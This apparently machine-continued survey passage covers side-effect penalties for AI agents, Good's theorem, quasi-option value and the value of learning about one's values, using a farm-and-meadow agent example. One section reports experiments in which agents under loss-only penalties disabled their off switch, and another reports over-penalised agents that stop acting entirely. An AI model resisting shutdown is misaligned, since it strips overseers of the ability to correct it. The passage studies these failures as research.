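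This repair creates a new problem, which Lindner and colleagues illustrate with an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. In the simulation, the agent does nothing after opening the door, so the real agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door does not reduce that penalty, so the agent has no reason to do it. The inaction baseline would encourage the agent to close the door, but would also encourage it to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues conclude that researchers need a new baseline that lets the agent close the door but prevents it from putting the vase back.

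Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for it. Where small disturbances grow quickly, as they do in the weather, almost any action leads to a very different future than inaction would. Lindner and colleagues expect an agent in such a world either to do nothing or, if the designers reduce the penalty enough for it to act, to cause harm that is penalized no differently from harmless change. The farm agent avoids these difficulties because leaving a meadow alone is easy and safe.

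### Counting gains as well as losses

Relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility preservation counts any change in what the agent can achieve. Turner and colleagues count gains too so that the agent is penalised for disabling its off switch. An agent that is switched off can achieve nothing, so disabling the switch leaves it with more options than doing nothing and being switched off. A penalty on losses alone gives it no reason to leave the switch intact. In their test, an agent using standard attainable utility preservation left the switch alone, but agents using relative reachability or a version of attainable utility preservation that counted only losses disabled it. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern under the inaction baseline.

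A penalty that counts gains as well as losses can discourage improvements. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose AI system finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and a penalty on all change would discourage it from doing so. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline but penalises only negative effects, so researchers have not settled whether to penalise gains.

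Both ways of counting consider only the agent's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticizes attainable utility preservation and a related method for this, and bases its own rule on harm to the person the agent is looking after. Actions that remove the agent's options often remove the designers' options too, as when a meadow is cleared. But an agent that disables its off switch preserves its own options by taking away the designers' ability to correct it.

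### Results in larger settings

Exact relative reachability requires computing the reachability between every pair of states, which is impractical in environments much larger than a tiny gridworld. In 2020 Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation on SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid and earns rewards for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. Green cells don't affect the score, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed them.

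The experiment used a single auxiliary reward that nobody had designed to protect green cells. A neural network learned to compress images from 100,000 steps of random play into one number, which served as the reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to maximise it, then trained on the game's own reward minus the penalty. It was compared with an ordinary agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

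| Task | Side effects, relative to the ordinary agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of the ordinary agent's |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These results showed that the method could reduce damage in a complicated world without always reducing performance, but its success was uneven. A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state prevented more side effects in the second and fourth tasks, where little changed unless the agent changed it. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent with the cruder penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. The agents were tested in the same environments they had trained in, so the table is little evidence of how they would perform in unfamiliar ones.

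At five times the usual final value of the penalty weight λ, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Similarly, in the gridworlds, the agent never reached its goal if λ was above 1, because reaching it ended the episode and the agent lost everything it could have achieved for the auxiliary rewards. On the farm, by contrast, λ has to be above 17 to have any effect. Designers often start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction may take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight automatically after each observed violation, using scores from weaker AI models in place of attainable values. In a text-based game, their method cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with about the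 same reward.

Much of the recent work on AI agents that use software tools labels the tools themselves instead of considering attainable values. Waghmare and Sufi sort 536 tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they class 115 as irreversible. The labels depend heavily on judgment, however. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were stricter. Some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

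*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded score instead. Before an agent acts, the program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action and rates each step from 0 to 1. A step that restores things exactly can score up to 1, one that leaves a cancellation fee scores less, and one that nobody can reverse scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the action if that score is below 0.8.

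They tried this with six AI models on simulated customer-service work for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Blocking improved the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four models did better on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two, which had scored highest on those tasks without the program, did worse on them and lost more than 0.2 each on the retail tasks. Task scores do not directly measure how much harm the program prevented, and six models are too few to establish a general rule. But the losses make sense if the stronger models' irreversible actions were usually correct, because the program scores only how well an agent could undo an action, not how likely the action is to be a mistake.

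## The value of waiting to learn, and what can outweigh it

To decide whether to wait before choosing what to do with the meadow, the agent has to calculate what it would gain by learning something first and what it would lose in the meantime. Measuring lost options is not enough to make that decision.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent who will use it well. Frank Ramsey had proved a version of this in the 1920s, in a note later printed as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990).

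Suppose an agent can either choose an option now or make an observation first. The observation has several possible results, and result k has probability P(k). Let U(a | k) be the expected utility of option a once the agent has seen k. Before the observation, the expected utility of a is the average of U(a | k) over all the results, so the two plans are worth

choosing now: maxₐ Σₖ P(k) · U(a | k)

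looking first: Σₖ P(k) · maxₐ U(a | k)

Let a* be the best option now. After any result k, the best option is at least as good as a*, because a* is still available. Averaging over the results, with weights P(k), shows that looking first is worth at least as much as choosing now. It is worth strictly more unless a* remains a best option after every possible result.

For example, if the agent sees a fence next door to the farm, its probability that the designers want flowers rises to about 0.77. If it sees no fence, the probability falls to about 0.09, because the designers want flowers in only 6 of the 69 versions of the farm without a fence. If the agent can look over the hedge before it decides, the values are as follows.

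| What the agent sees | Probability | Clearing | Leaving | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fence | 0.31 | −13.2 | 0 | 0 |
| No fence | 0.69 | +7.4 | 0 | +7.4 |
| Average | | +1 | 0 | +5.1 |

Looking raises the agent's expected value from 1 to 5.1, even though the fence is imperfect evidence. Certain knowledge would raise it to 0.7 × 10 = 7.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, explains the result with a graph of the best option's value against the agent's probabilities. If p is the probability that the designers want flowers, the best option on the farm is worth 10 − 30p when p is below one third and 0 when it is above, so the graph slopes down and then turns flat. Evidence moves p up or down from 0.3 but leaves its average at 0.3, and because the graph flattens at one third, the agent gains more from the downward moves than it loses from the upward ones. Evidence that could only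 move p to 0.28 or 0.32 would be worth nothing, since the agent would clear the meadow in both cases.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

1. The information is free and arrives before the agent has to choose.
2. Getting the information changes neither the state of the world nor the options.
3. The agent will update its beliefs by Bayes's rule and then take the option with the highest expected utility.
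4. The agent is certain that it will do both.
5. The agent values an option by averaging over states whose probabilities do not depend on which option it takes.

Skyrms shows how the second assumption can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check. A compulsive loser, who reads the evidence correctly and then picks the worst option, violates the third. Followers of evidential decision theory, who treat their own acts as evidence about the world, can have reason to refuse free information. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adds cases in which knowing something makes an option worse, as when a plot summary spoils a crime novel. None of these problems arises for the farm agent when it looks over the hedge, provided it trusts its own reasoning.

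Evidence about what people value is often vague, but the theorem does not require the agent to learn a definite fact. Skyrms describes how Paul Graves extended it to experiences that only shift the agent's probabilities. The agent must trust its future beliefs. If it supposes that it will later give a claim a probability of 0.8, it must give the claim that probability now, under that supposition. Skyrms argues that this trust is enough even when the agent changes its mind just by thinking. An agent that expects someone to flatter it into a new opinion does not meet the condition.

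### Quasi-option value

Good's theorem compares choosing now with choosing later from the same options. An agent that takes an irreversible action now has nothing left to choose when the evidence arrives. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher built this into a model of land development, as did Claude Henry. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) presents the model in a simpler notation that Michael Hanemann introduced.

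A planner decides whether to develop a piece of wild land in each of two periods. Let d₁ be 1 if the planner develops it in the first period and 0 if not, and define d₂ likewise for the second. Development is permanent. First-period benefits B₁(d₁) are known, but second-period benefits B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ) depend on an unknown θ, such as the medicinal value of a plant that grows on the land. The planner maximises expected benefits and has no aversion to risk.

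Write V* for the value of a first-period choice if the planner will learn nothing, and V̂ for its value if the planner will learn θ before the second period. Then

V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{ E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)] }

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[ max{ B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ) } ]

V*(1) = V̂(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

A planner who leaves the land alone can still choose later whether to develop it. Without learning anything more, the planner can only pick the option with the higher average value, but a planner who learns the options' values first can pick the better one in each case. By the reasoning behind Good's theorem, the value of preserving the land with learning, V̂(0), is therefore never below its value without learning, V*(0). After development the two values are equal, because the planner can no longer act on what it learns. The prospect of learning can therefore make preservation more attractive, but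 it can never do the same for development. Economists call this the irreversibility effect, and the difference V̂(0) − V*(0) is called quasi-option value.

The meadow fits this model, with clearing it as the development. The mean reward from the first period of crops is +0.1. All later periods together are worth +9 today if the signal is right and −18 if the designers want flowers.

| First-period choice | Value without learning | Value with certain knowledge after one period |
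|---|---|---|
| Leave the meadow | 0.9 | 6.3 |
| Clear it | 1 | 1 |

Quasi-option value is 6.3 − 0.9 = 5.4. This equals the 0.3 probability that the designers want flowers, multiplied by the 18 that the agent saves in that case by knowing. The value of information in the whole problem is slightly lower, at 5.3, because the agent's best choice is worth 6.3 with learning and 1 without it.

The two numbers differ because they assume different alternatives to waiting for the information. If somebody offers to tell the agent next period what its designers want, the agent should give up at most 5.3 in reward for that information, since it could otherwise clear the meadow now for +1. If the law already forbids clearing this period, the same information is worth 5.4, because the agent could otherwise clear next period for only 0.9. Quasi-option value is this second number, the value of the information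 given that the agent keeps the meadow for now.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, calls quasi-option value "distinct from but bounded by the value of information", which is its lower bound. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, had already stated that quasi-option value is at least as large as the value of information, and Fisher and Hanemann prove it case by case. If the planner would preserve the land with or without learning, the two values are equal. If the planner would develop the land either way, the value of information is zero and quasi-option value is zero or more. If learning changes the planner's choice from development to preservation, as on the farm, quasi-option value is larger by the amount that development was better than preservation without learning.

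In this model quasi-option value is never negative, but it can be too small to justify waiting. Suppose the farm agent is 96% sure of its signal. Knowledge would then save it 18 with probability 0.04, so quasi-option value is 0.72. The first period of crops has a mean reward of 0.88, which is larger, so the agent should clear now. *Quasi-option value* (1987) argues that, when learning does not depend on development, the claim that this value can be negative confuses it with the net benefit of preservation, which can have either sign.

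If the agent will learn which reward is true, the value of waiting also depends on the spread of the candidate rewards. Rewards of +10 and −23 a period have the same mean as +1 and −2, so clearing now is worth 1 with either pair. Waiting to learn is worth 63 with the wider pair and 6.3 with the narrower one.

Fisher and Hanemann give a partly hypothetical example. A wild perennial relative of corn grows in the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico, and plant breeders might use it to make corn cheaper to grow. They assume a 25% chance of any benefit from preserving the land, up to about $6.8 billion, and a 90% chance of a benefit from developing it, up to $7 billion. The expected future benefits are $3.11 billion for development and $0.76 billion for preservation. Quasi-option value is $0.33 billion, so the planner should develop now only if the current benefit of development exceeds that of preservation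 by more than this amount. A planner who replaced the unknown benefits with their expected values would develop for any current gain. The correction is modest in this example, at about a tenth of the expected future benefit of development.

The vocabulary in this literature is confusing. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, traces "option value" to Burton Weisbrod, who introduced it in 1964 as the value of keeping a good available, beyond the value of its expected consumption. Later economists connected that idea with risk aversion and found it could be positive or negative. Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" to distinguish their concept from Weisbrod's, but many writers have since dropped the prefix.

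Business economists have a similar concept. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compare a firm that can postpone an investment with one that must invest now or never, and call the difference in value the option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that this is the same quantity as quasi-option value. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* finds flaws in a version of his proof and divides the firm's option value into quasi-option value and the value of postponement regardless of uncertainty. For the farm agent, the option to postpone is worth 5.3, made up of 5.4 from learning and −0.1 from starting a period late. Postponement can also be worthwhile without any learning, for example if a drought is certain to ruin this year's crops.

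### How good and how soon the evidence must be

The farm agent has so far expected certain knowledge after one period. Suppose it will instead get a single report that is right with probability a, whichever hypothesis is true, and will clear the meadow only if the report favours crops. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × [0.7a × 10 − 0.3(1 − a) × 20] = 0.9 × (13a − 6)

This is more than 1 only if a is above about 0.547. A report that is right 54% of the time could still change the agent's choice, but the improvement would not make up for the lost period. Below about 53.8%, the agent would clear regardless of the report.

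A report barely better than a coin toss is enough to justify waiting here because the agent's doubt is already close to the tipping point of one third. An agent that is 90% sure of its signal expects +7 from clearing now, so it should wait only for a report that is right more than about 89% of the time. If it is more than about 95% sure, it shouldn't wait one period even to learn the answer for certain.

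The evidence can also take too long to be worth waiting for. If certain knowledge arrives after n periods, waiting is worth 0.9ⁿ × 7. With the original probabilities, this exceeds the value of clearing now, which is 1, only if the wait is 18 periods or fewer. An agent that expects an answer in 20 periods should clear now, unless partial evidence will arrive sooner.

Repeated evidence usually becomes less useful as it accumulates. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* proves this for its choice between a known reward and one observed with random error. If the errors have standard deviation σ and the decision maker has taken j readings, one more reading can raise the expected value of the better reward by at most

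σ / √(2πj(j + 1))

This limit falls roughly in proportion to 1/j, while the penalty for each further reading stays the same. Waiting therefore eventually stops being worthwhile, provided that the penalty for one more wait exceeds a fixed upper bound on the penalty for collecting a reward. In the paper's example, σ is 0.5, the penalty for each wait is 0.05, and the penalty for reaching either reward is at most about 0.025. No reading after the eighth can change the decision maker's expected result. The argument for waiting does not support endless delay in this setting, even though some uncertainty always remains.

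The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* treats the size of the gain from delay in real decisions as an empirical question. The farm figures show how much can depend on the answer. To justify waiting, a planner has to say how much more will be known later, how soon and at what cost.

### Preference for flexibility

In most of the environmental examples, the planner is unsure about facts, such as what a plant can cure, whereas the farm agent is unsure what is valuable. The calculation is the same in both cases, and a 1979 theorem by the economist David Kreps connects it especially closely to uncertainty about values.

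Kreps studied how people choose between menus, or sets of options to pick from later. Someone who knows her tastes gains nothing from a longer menu unless it adds something she likes better. If she prefers flowers to crops, she is indifferent between a field that must stay a meadow and one she may keep as meadow or plough for crops. Many people would still prefer the second field, and Kreps asked what we can infer from that preference.

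He assumed that a person can rank all menus consistently and that adding options never makes a menu worse. He also assumed that if adding some options to a menu is worth nothing, then adding them to a larger menu that contains the first is worth nothing either. He proved that anyone who meets these conditions, with finitely many options, ranks menus by a formula of the form

value of a menu = Σₛ max U(z, s)

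where the maximum is over the options z on the menu and the sum is over a set of possible tastes s. She behaves as if she will discover which taste she has and then choose the best option for it. Good's theorem starts from uncertainty and derives a value for keeping options open. Kreps starts from a preference for open options and derives a description in terms of uncertain tastes.

The farm agent fits the formula if we ignore the loss from delay. A menu with only "clear" is worth 7 − 6 = 1, a menu with only "leave" is worth 0, and a menu with both is worth 7.

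The formula shows that valuing flexibility and being unsure of one's tastes can be two descriptions of the same behaviour. It does not show that the person really has these doubts, and it cannot separate how likely a taste is from how much is at stake if she has it. A 30% chance of losing 20 and a 60% chance of losing 10 both contribute −6, and an observer who saw only her choices between menus could not tell them apart. The common-scale problem therefore remains, but the person can rank her menus without solving it.

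Andrea Beltratti, Graciela Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal applied uncertain preferences to conservation in the 1990s. They modelled people who decide how quickly to use up an environmental asset that they cannot restore, without knowing how much later generations will care about it. Here the uncertainty is about tastes that may not exist yet. We can change the farm example to match. Suppose everybody agrees that crops are worth +0.1 this period, but from next period on they will be worth either +1 or −2, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Clearing now is still worth 1, and waiting is still worth 6.3.

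The average future taste is the same as today's, but the agent still has reason to wait if it thinks people might come to care more about flowers and expects to find out before it clears the land. It must also accept that later tastes should count rather than today's. A landowner who regards her grandchildren's indifference to wildflowers as a mistake would not wait to find out whether they are indifferent.

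### When the prospect of learning favours commitment

The irreversibility effect holds in a model where the planner makes an all-or-nothing choice that removes later options. Hanemann notes that some conclusions need to change when the planner can choose from a continuous range of development levels. In other cases, the prospect of better information can be a reason to make a larger irreversible commitment now.

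Suppose the farm agent gives the flower hypothesis a probability of 0.4, so clearing is worth −2 on average. It can build a barn this period by permanently giving up 1 unit of value. If the designers want crops, the barn will raise the total value of the crops from 10 to 13, starting next period. If they want flowers, the barn is useless and clearing still loses 20.

If the agent will learn nothing, it should not build the barn. Even with the barn, clearing the meadow next period would be worth 0.9 × (0.6 × 13 − 0.4 × 20) = −0.18, so the agent would leave the meadow alone and the barn would be wasted. If the agent will learn for certain what the designers want, it will clear the meadow whenever they want crops. The barn then adds 0.9 × 0.6 × 3 = 1.62, which is more than the barn costs. The prospect of learning leads the agent to spend something it cannot recover, because the barn makes one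 of its later options more valuable.

Larry Epstein found a general condition for such cases in 1980. Better information spreads out the beliefs an agent may hold when it makes its later choice. The effect on the first choice depends on how the advantage of committing more changes with those later beliefs. Better information favours more commitment if the graph of that advantage bends upwards, and less if it bends downwards.

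Both farm examples fit this condition. In the meadow problem with a 30% chance of flowers, having already cleared adds nothing to the value after the first period at the agent's current belief, since the agent would clear next period anyway. It also adds nothing if the agent becomes certain of crops, and it loses 18 in today's value if the agent becomes certain of flowers. Learning therefore moves the average from 0 to −5.4, which is the quasi-option value with its sign reversed. The barn also adds nothing at the agent's current belief, but it adds 2.7 in today's value if the agent becomes certain of crops and nothing if it becomes certain of flowers. Learning moves that average from 0 to +1.62.

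Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich applied this kind of analysis to the precautionary principle in 2000. In their model, a society consumes something that benefits it now but leaves behind a pollutant that may harm it later. If scientists will learn more about the danger, the society can adjust its later consumption. The prospect of learning more might be a reason to pollute less until the results are in, but it also makes the future easier to manage, which is a reason to worry less now.

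Which consideration outweighs the other depends on the society's attitude to risk. In the version without an irreversibility constraint, and for a common class of utility functions, the prospect of more information reduces pollution now only if "prudence" is more than twice risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how much a risky future makes them save today. For the often-used utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, this condition holds only if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1, and many economists think it is higher.

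These results limit what premise 3 of the argument can support. To conclude that it should commit less, an agent has to know both that evidence will come and how its present choice will affect what it can do with that evidence. Clearing the whole meadow is an easy case because it leaves no later choice. For partial commitments, such as building a barn or a road to the edge of the meadow, the agent has to work out the value of each option.

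### When waiting is irreversible

The farm agent can wait without losing the chance to clear, but many agents lose options by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, study pollution, where failing to act may be irreversible. When nutrients run into a lake, algae multiply. Even if the inflow stops, the algae stay above their earlier level, because they sink, decay and release the nutrients again. Trout may never return, since another fish can take their place while they are gone.

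In their model, an authority decides in each of three periods whether to control the pollution, and learns a little more each time. It may be able to use what it learns whether or not it controls now. The effect of learning is therefore the difference between two conditional values of information, one for controlling now and one for not controlling now, and either can be larger. If the authority can stop controlling later but cannot revive the lake, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for controlling now. Postponing control "until more is known" would therefore misapply the irreversibility argument.

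The farm agent faces a similar problem if its permit to clear the meadow might lapse. If the probability of this happening during the first period is e, waiting for certain knowledge is worth (1 − e) × 6.3, which is more than 1 as long as e is below about 84%. If the permit is sure to lapse, leaving the meadow is as final as clearing it. The agent will learn what its designers want too late to use the information, so it should just compare the mean rewards and clear.

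Precaution can also have costs that can't be recovered. A city that builds a treatment plant may later resume polluting, but it won't get back the money it spent on construction. Charles Kolstad examined this conflict for climate policy in work published in 1996. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere, which favours early cuts, but money spent on equipment to reduce emissions is sunk, which favours waiting. He pointed out that the persistence of the gases makes learning relevant only if people might later want to lower the amount in the atmosphere faster than they could by cutting emissions to zero. In his simulations, the sunk investment had the stronger effect.

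That result depends on how the model represents damage. A gradual rise in temperature allows society to make up for earlier emissions, whereas the loss of an ice sheet might not. But Kolstad's basic point applies to any argument based on irreversibility, because the agent has to compare what each choice makes permanent. If the farm agent could keep the meadow alive for another period only by building a wall, it should build the wall if it costs less than 5.3 and clear the meadow if it costs more.

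### Evidence that arrives after the loss

An agent that is certain to learn the truth may still gain nothing from it. In *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026) prove this for agents that plan several steps ahead and can change course after an observation. They give two examples in which an agent tries to reach a goal quickly.

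In one example, the direct path takes 10 steps but crosses ice. The agent falls through with probability 0.5 and is then stuck until step 50, so the path takes 30 steps on average. A detour takes 20. Crossing is certain to reveal whether the ice holds, but only once the agent has fallen through or reached the other side. In the other example, two doors lead to the goal and one of them is locked. Guessing takes 14 steps on average. Walking to a switch that shows which door is locked takes 2 extra steps and reaching the goal then takes 10, for a total of 12, so the agent should check the switch first.

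Their proof covers the case where, by the time the agent can observe anything, it is either in a state from which it can never reach the goal or in one particular safe state. If it can't reach the goal, every plan fails. If it is in the safe state, it faces the same situation however it got there, so one continuation is best. A plan that can respond to the observation is therefore worth no more than the best fixed plan.

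Their experiments with simulated robots fit this result. On four tasks where failure came without warning, preventing the planner from responding to observations lowered its success rate by only 1 to 4 percentage points. On the locked-door task, when the planner used the true simulator instead of a learned model, letting it respond to observations raised its success rate from 59% to 87%.

If its designers never mentioned flowers until they saw a bare field, the farm agent would be in the same position as the agent on the ice. It would learn from their complaint that the flowers mattered, but only after the meadow was gone. Waiting would not help, because nothing would prompt the designers to speak while the meadow was still there. So if clearing is the agent's only source of evidence and it must clear everything or nothing, it should clear the meadow for +1.

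In the standard model, Fisher and Hanemann assume that what the planner learns does not depend on how much land it develops, since researchers discover a plant's uses by studying it rather than by developing its habitat. If development does produce evidence, a small irreversible step can be worth taking for the information. Suppose the farm agent can clear a tenth of the meadow and watch how its designers react over the next period. The trial plot has an expected value of 0.1. If the designers approve, the agent clears the rest, which adds 0.9 × 0.7 × 9 = 5.67. The total of 5.77 is far better than clearing everything at once, and not much worse than the 6.3 the agent could expect if the designers volunteered the same information.

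## Whether it is always worth learning about one's own values

According to Good's theorem, free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent who will use it well. The theorem assumes that the agent knows its options and how much each outcome is worth to it, and is unsure only about the state of the world. The farm agent meets these conditions even though it is uncertain about its reward, because its designers' wishes are part of the state of the world. The landowner who is unsure how much wildflowers matter to her may not meet them, since thinking the matter over may change both her values and her idea of what she could do with the field.

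### Values as an unknown quantity

One way to extend the theorem is to treat the landowner's values as another fact she doesn't know. Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot introduced this approach, called "adaptive utility", in the 1970s. A person's utility function contains an unknown parameter, such as how much she enjoys a period of flowers. She acts, compares her enjoyment with what she expected, and updates her probabilities by Bayes's rule. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe early exploration as an investment in information, since a person who explores more at the start learns her utility function sooner. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, argues that anyone who accepts the traditional axioms of utility theory should maximise expected utility in this setting too, averaging over the preferences she might have.

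Good's proof then applies unchanged. If the landowner has the same probabilities and payoffs as the farm agent, and a summer spent in the meadow would resolve her uncertainty, waiting is worth 6.3 and clearing now is worth 1. But she cannot learn everything by trial in time to use it, because the only way to discover how she would feel about having destroyed the meadow is to destroy it.

MacAskill and colleagues apply the same calculation to what they call moral information, meaning any experience, argument or intuition that ought to change someone's moral beliefs. In their example, the leader of a foundation has $10 million to give. Malaria prevention would provide 100,000 extra years of healthy life. A campaign to free hens from cages would be worth the equivalent of 3.8 million years on one moral view, but she gives that view a 1% probability. The campaign's expected value is therefore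 38,000 years, so she would choose malaria prevention. If she could learn the moral truth for certain, she would have a 1% chance of switching to the hens and gaining the equivalent of 3.7 million years. That makes the knowledge worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at the $100 per year that malaria prevention costs.

Moral research is never that reliable. The value of consulting the philosophical literature falls quickly if it is sometimes wrong.

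| Chance that the literature gives the right answer | Value of consulting it, in years of healthy life |
|---|---|
| 100% | 37,000 |
| 90% | About 23,000 |
| 75% | About 3,000 |
| 70% | 0 |

Below about 73%, the leader would fund malaria prevention whatever the philosophers concluded, so she would gain nothing by asking them. The example also assumes that she already has a common scale, meaning that she knows how many hens would equal one healthy year if hens mattered.

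### Refining an option before choosing it

In London and Mohseni's model of reflection, a person starts with roughly described options and then considers them in more detail, rather than estimating a fixed number. The model uses Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's framework, in which actions, states and outcomes are all propositions, and any proposition can be divided into more specific ones.

Refining an option A means dividing it into two more specific options, A₁ and A₂. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values that the person will give these after thinking about them, which she doesn't yet know. Let q be the probability, also as she will judge it then, that A takes the form A₁ if she chooses it. London and Mohseni assume that

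current value of A = E[ q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂ ]

which they call the refinement reflection principle. It means that she doesn't expect further thought to raise or lower her valuation of A on average. They also assume that u₁ and u₂ have some chance of being different.

The proof is short. The larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and it is strictly more if they differ and both have some weight. So

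E[ max(u₁, u₂) ] > E[ q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂ ] = current value of A

If A was her best option, she expects to do strictly better by refining it before she acts. Good's theorem guarantees only that free information does no harm. London and Mohseni derive a strict gain because they assume that thought may reveal a difference within the option she was about to take.

Suppose the landowner values clearing the meadow at +1 and leaving it at 0, and has never considered how she would clear it. She might plough in spring, or collect the seed first and plough in autumn. If she gave it no thought, she would be equally likely to do either.

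| What she finds on reflection | Probability | Plough in spring | Collect seed, plough in autumn | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The difference doesn't matter to her | 0.5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The difference matters to her | 0.5 | −3 | +5 | +1 | +5 |
| Expected value | | | | +1 | +3 |

Reflection raises her expected value from 1 to 3, although her average opinion of clearing stays the same in every case.

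She gains only because she controls the timing. If she had instead divided "clear the meadow" into "clear it and have a dry summer" and "clear it and have a wet summer", she would have understood her prospects better but could not have chosen between them. The theorem therefore applies only when the finer descriptions are options she can choose between.

The theorem also compares reflecting first with acting and never reflecting. Like Good's theorem, it gives a reason to wait only if the action is hard to undo. Otherwise, the landowner could clear the meadow today and think about it over the winter.

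### Free reflection and predictable changes of mind

Thinking takes time, which reduces its value. If the landowner needs one period to think, reflecting first is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, still more than clearing at once. If she needs more than ten periods, she should clear now. London and Mohseni give a stopping rule for someone who can refine her options repeatedly, losing a fixed amount of value each time. She should continue as long as the expected gain from the next refinement is at least as large as that loss. The rule is optimal if the expected gain shrinks at every step, but in moral thought it may not. An argument may change her view only in its second half, and if she followed the rule, she would stop before reaching it.

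The reflection principle is harder to satisfy than it looks. MacAskill and colleagues observe that philosophers are much more likely than the general public to think it wrong to eat factory-farmed meat. Someone about to study ethics can therefore predict which way her views may move. If she thinks studying ethics improves judgment, the principle requires her to move towards the philosophers' view now. If she thinks students just pick up their teachers' opinions, she has no reason to move, but she violates the principle by not moving.

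It can then be rational to avoid reflection. Suppose the landowner values clearing the meadow at −1, and expects that a week with a property developer would leave her valuing it at +5. If she thinks the developer would wear her down without teaching her anything, then by her present values the week would lose her 1, because she would clear the meadow when she ought to leave it. London and Mohseni set such cases aside because they want to model a person who works out more precisely what she is already committed to, not one whose preferences have been changed by something else.

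But the principle does not fully exclude transformed preferences, because it restricts only the average. For example, a drug might pick one of the two ways of clearing the meadow at random, add 4 to the value she gives it and subtract 4 from the value she gives the other. Her valuations become +5 and −3, which still average +1. The drug meets both of London and Mohseni's assumptions, so the theorem implies a gain of 4, yet by her present values both methods are still worth +1 and she has gained nothing. To exclude the drug, she must trust her future values as Skyrms requires an agent to trust its future beliefs. That means she must now value an option at +5 on the supposition that she will later value it at +5. With this addition the result is sound, but it applies only to reflection that she already trusts.

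London and Mohseni also offer a partial way around the common-scale problem. Suppose the landowner cares about income and flowers but can't say how much income a given number of flowers is worth. Clearing the meadow would earn her more but leave fewer flowers. When she refines the option of clearing, she may think of sowing wildflowers as a seed crop, which could earn more than wheat and support more flowers than the old meadow. She can then choose the seed crop without setting an exchange rate between income and flowers. London and Mohseni prove that such a discovery has a positive probability, but their proof assumes that she already gives some probability to a range of cases like it.

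### Rita and the oracle

So far the agent has been unsure what outcomes are worth, but it might also be unsure how it should make decisions. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, gives an example of a person considering two theories, both of which imply that she should not find out which of them is true.

Rita has a sticker worth 32 to her. She can trade it for a bet on a fair coin, which wins her a mug worth 96 on heads and nothing on tails. She gives probability one half to ordinary expected utility theory and one half to a form of risk-weighted utility theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended as a rational way to be averse to risk. The version Russell uses starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. The bet therefore scores 0 + (1/2)² × 96 = 24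 on the risk-weighted theory and 48 on expected utility theory. Keeping the sticker scores 32 on both.

Rita can also consult an oracle that always knows which decision theory is right. If it names expected utility, she will gamble, and if it names risk-weighted utility, she will pass. Asking therefore gives her a 1/4 chance of 96, a 1/4 chance of 0 and a 1/2 chance of 32. Its expected utility is 24 + 0 + 16 = 40. Its risk-weighted utility is

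0 + (3/4)² × 32 + (1/4)² × 64 = 18 + 4 = 22

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility | Average of the two | Russell's conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Pass | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

Asking is worse than gambling on both theories. It is still worse if we average them, or use any other rule that follows the theories whenever they agree.

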